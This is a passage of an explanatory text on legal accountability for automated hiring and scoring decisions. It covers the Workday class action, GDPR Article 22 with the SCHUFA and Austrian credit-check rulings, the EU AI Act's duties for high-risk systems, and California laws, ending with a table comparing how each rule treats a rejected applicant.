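On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the larger classes and to break up the age group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately to determine whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says two different companies built the features using different data, and each customer decides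 whether to switch them on. Workday says in a Reuters report carried by Boursorama that most customers have never used the skills-matching feature.

Customers do seem able to leave the features off. Baltimore uses Workday but told reporters that it had not adopted the AI screening (*The Spokesman-Review*, "AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims"). Many of the 15,000 people may therefore have applied to employers whose software never scored them, and Workday says there is no evidence that most were scored.

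Workday also says that the plaintiffs' sworn statements describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the plaintiffs' case less than it seems to, because most job applications fail, and people would report many rejections from both groups of employers even if the features made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, both with the features on and with them off.

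The plaintiffs have struggled to get the records for such a comparison. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, since the plaintiffs had not shown that it controlled them. But *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that some of the outside organisations the plaintiffs had asked for records told them to ask Workday instead. Workday says the data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages, so their expert could not analyse age. Some of the relevant evidence in this case exists, but privilege and contracts keep it from the plaintiffs. This is a different problem from the one Matthias feared, which was that nobody could know why a learning machine harmed someone.

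Workday has lost several arguments about who can sue it and under which laws. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age (Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. In June she allowed claims under California law and held that a vendor is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). No court has found that the software discriminated or made hiring decisions, and Lin will not hear the two November motions until 9 March 2027.

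Meanwhile, employers can't avoid liability by blaming the vendor. Federal discrimination law covers applicants whom software screens out before any human review, as The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains, and an employer is liable for an unlawful decision whether a person or a system made it. Having a recruiter click "reject" therefore doesn't change the employer's duty. In another lawsuit, filed in January 2026 against the hiring platform Eightfold AI, the plaintiffs want its rankings of applicants treated as credit reports. If they succeed, applicants could see the data about them and have errors corrected without having to prove discrimination.

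### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law gives people rights over automated decisions even where nobody alleges discrimination. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

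Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation can't avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. European data-protection authorities said in guidelines of 2018 that fabricated human involvement doesn't count, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it refused to give details, calling them a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German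 court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the court reasoned, the woman could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

This is close to Lin's reasoning about vendors, but the ruling is harder to apply to hiring. SCHUFA compiled its own data and sold scores to many lenders. A vendor that tests applicants on one employer's instructions is usually only a "processor" under the GDPR, and the employer remains responsible for the decision. The court also set no threshold for "draws strongly". A company that rejects everyone who scores below 110 clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is harder to say whether a company that follows the flag for seven applicants in ten does.

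In a second case, C-203/22, an Austrian woman couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, an authority or court would have to weigh that claim against her right to know.

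Article 22 may become weaker. Currently, a company that relies on the contract exception must show that automation is necessary. The 2018 guidelines give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, far more than the freight company's 400. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the amendments that postponed parts of the EU's AI Act, and Article 22 will change only if the European Parliament and the member states agree.

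### The AI Act's duties for employers and schools

The AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide admission to schools, mark students' work, judge what level of education someone should receive or watch for cheating in exams. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A private firm can keep using a system that was on the market before that date without meeting them, unless the system's design changes significantly.

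The developer must assess risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works, and build it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The design must help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. The employer or school must follow the developer's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system on them. It must also assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A person seriously harmed by a decision can ask the employer or school to explain the system's role in it.

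A manager with three minutes per file and no training would not meet this standard. But the Act doesn't require a person to review every decision. An employer could meet the oversight duty by having a trained person monitor the system overall, and still breach Article 22 by letting it reject individuals.

The Act also covers only AI, and its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. It therefore probably doesn't apply to Dana's reasoning test, which uses an answer key and a fixed cut-off. Ofqual's grading formula would probably have been excluded for the same reason, even if England had still been in the EU. Article 22, by contrast, applies to both simple and complex software.

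### California

A California law of September 2026 puts the duty on employers, who may not let AI alone decide to fire someone. It is one of several recent state measures on AI at work, and Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) also mentions new laws on layoffs and surveillance. The law protects people who already have jobs, so it would not help Dana. How much it protects employees depends on what it requires a human to do. If "alone" means only that no person approved the decision, a supervisor's signature would satisfy the law. To prevent this, an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone.

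California's privacy regulations are clearer on this point and do cover hiring. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making must tell applicants beforehand and explain the result on request. In some cases they must also let people opt out or appeal to a person. A business avoids these duties only if the human decision-maker knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

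Dana's case shows how differently the rules treat the same click. The table assumes that each rule covers the freight company and that the relevant date has passed.

| Rule | Software rejects Dana overnight for scoring below 110 | The manager clicks "reject" without opening her file |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate-impact law | Applies if the cut-off excludes one group more | Applies in the same way |
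| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Probably applies, because the review is a token one |
| EU AI Act | Probably does not apply to a fixed test; would apply to an AI score | The same, and an untrained overseer would breach it |
| California's privacy regulations | Apply | Apply, because the click does not count as human involvement |
| California's law on firing | Does not cover applicants | Does not cover applicants |

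If the manager spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 300 rejected applicants, he would need 50 hours. If he reviewed only those who asked, and 30 did, he would need five hours, and one of those applicants might be Dana with proof that the site had frozen. But most people won't ask if they don't know that software scored them. The vendor has the server log, so it could find every interrupted test in a few minutes without waiting for complaints.
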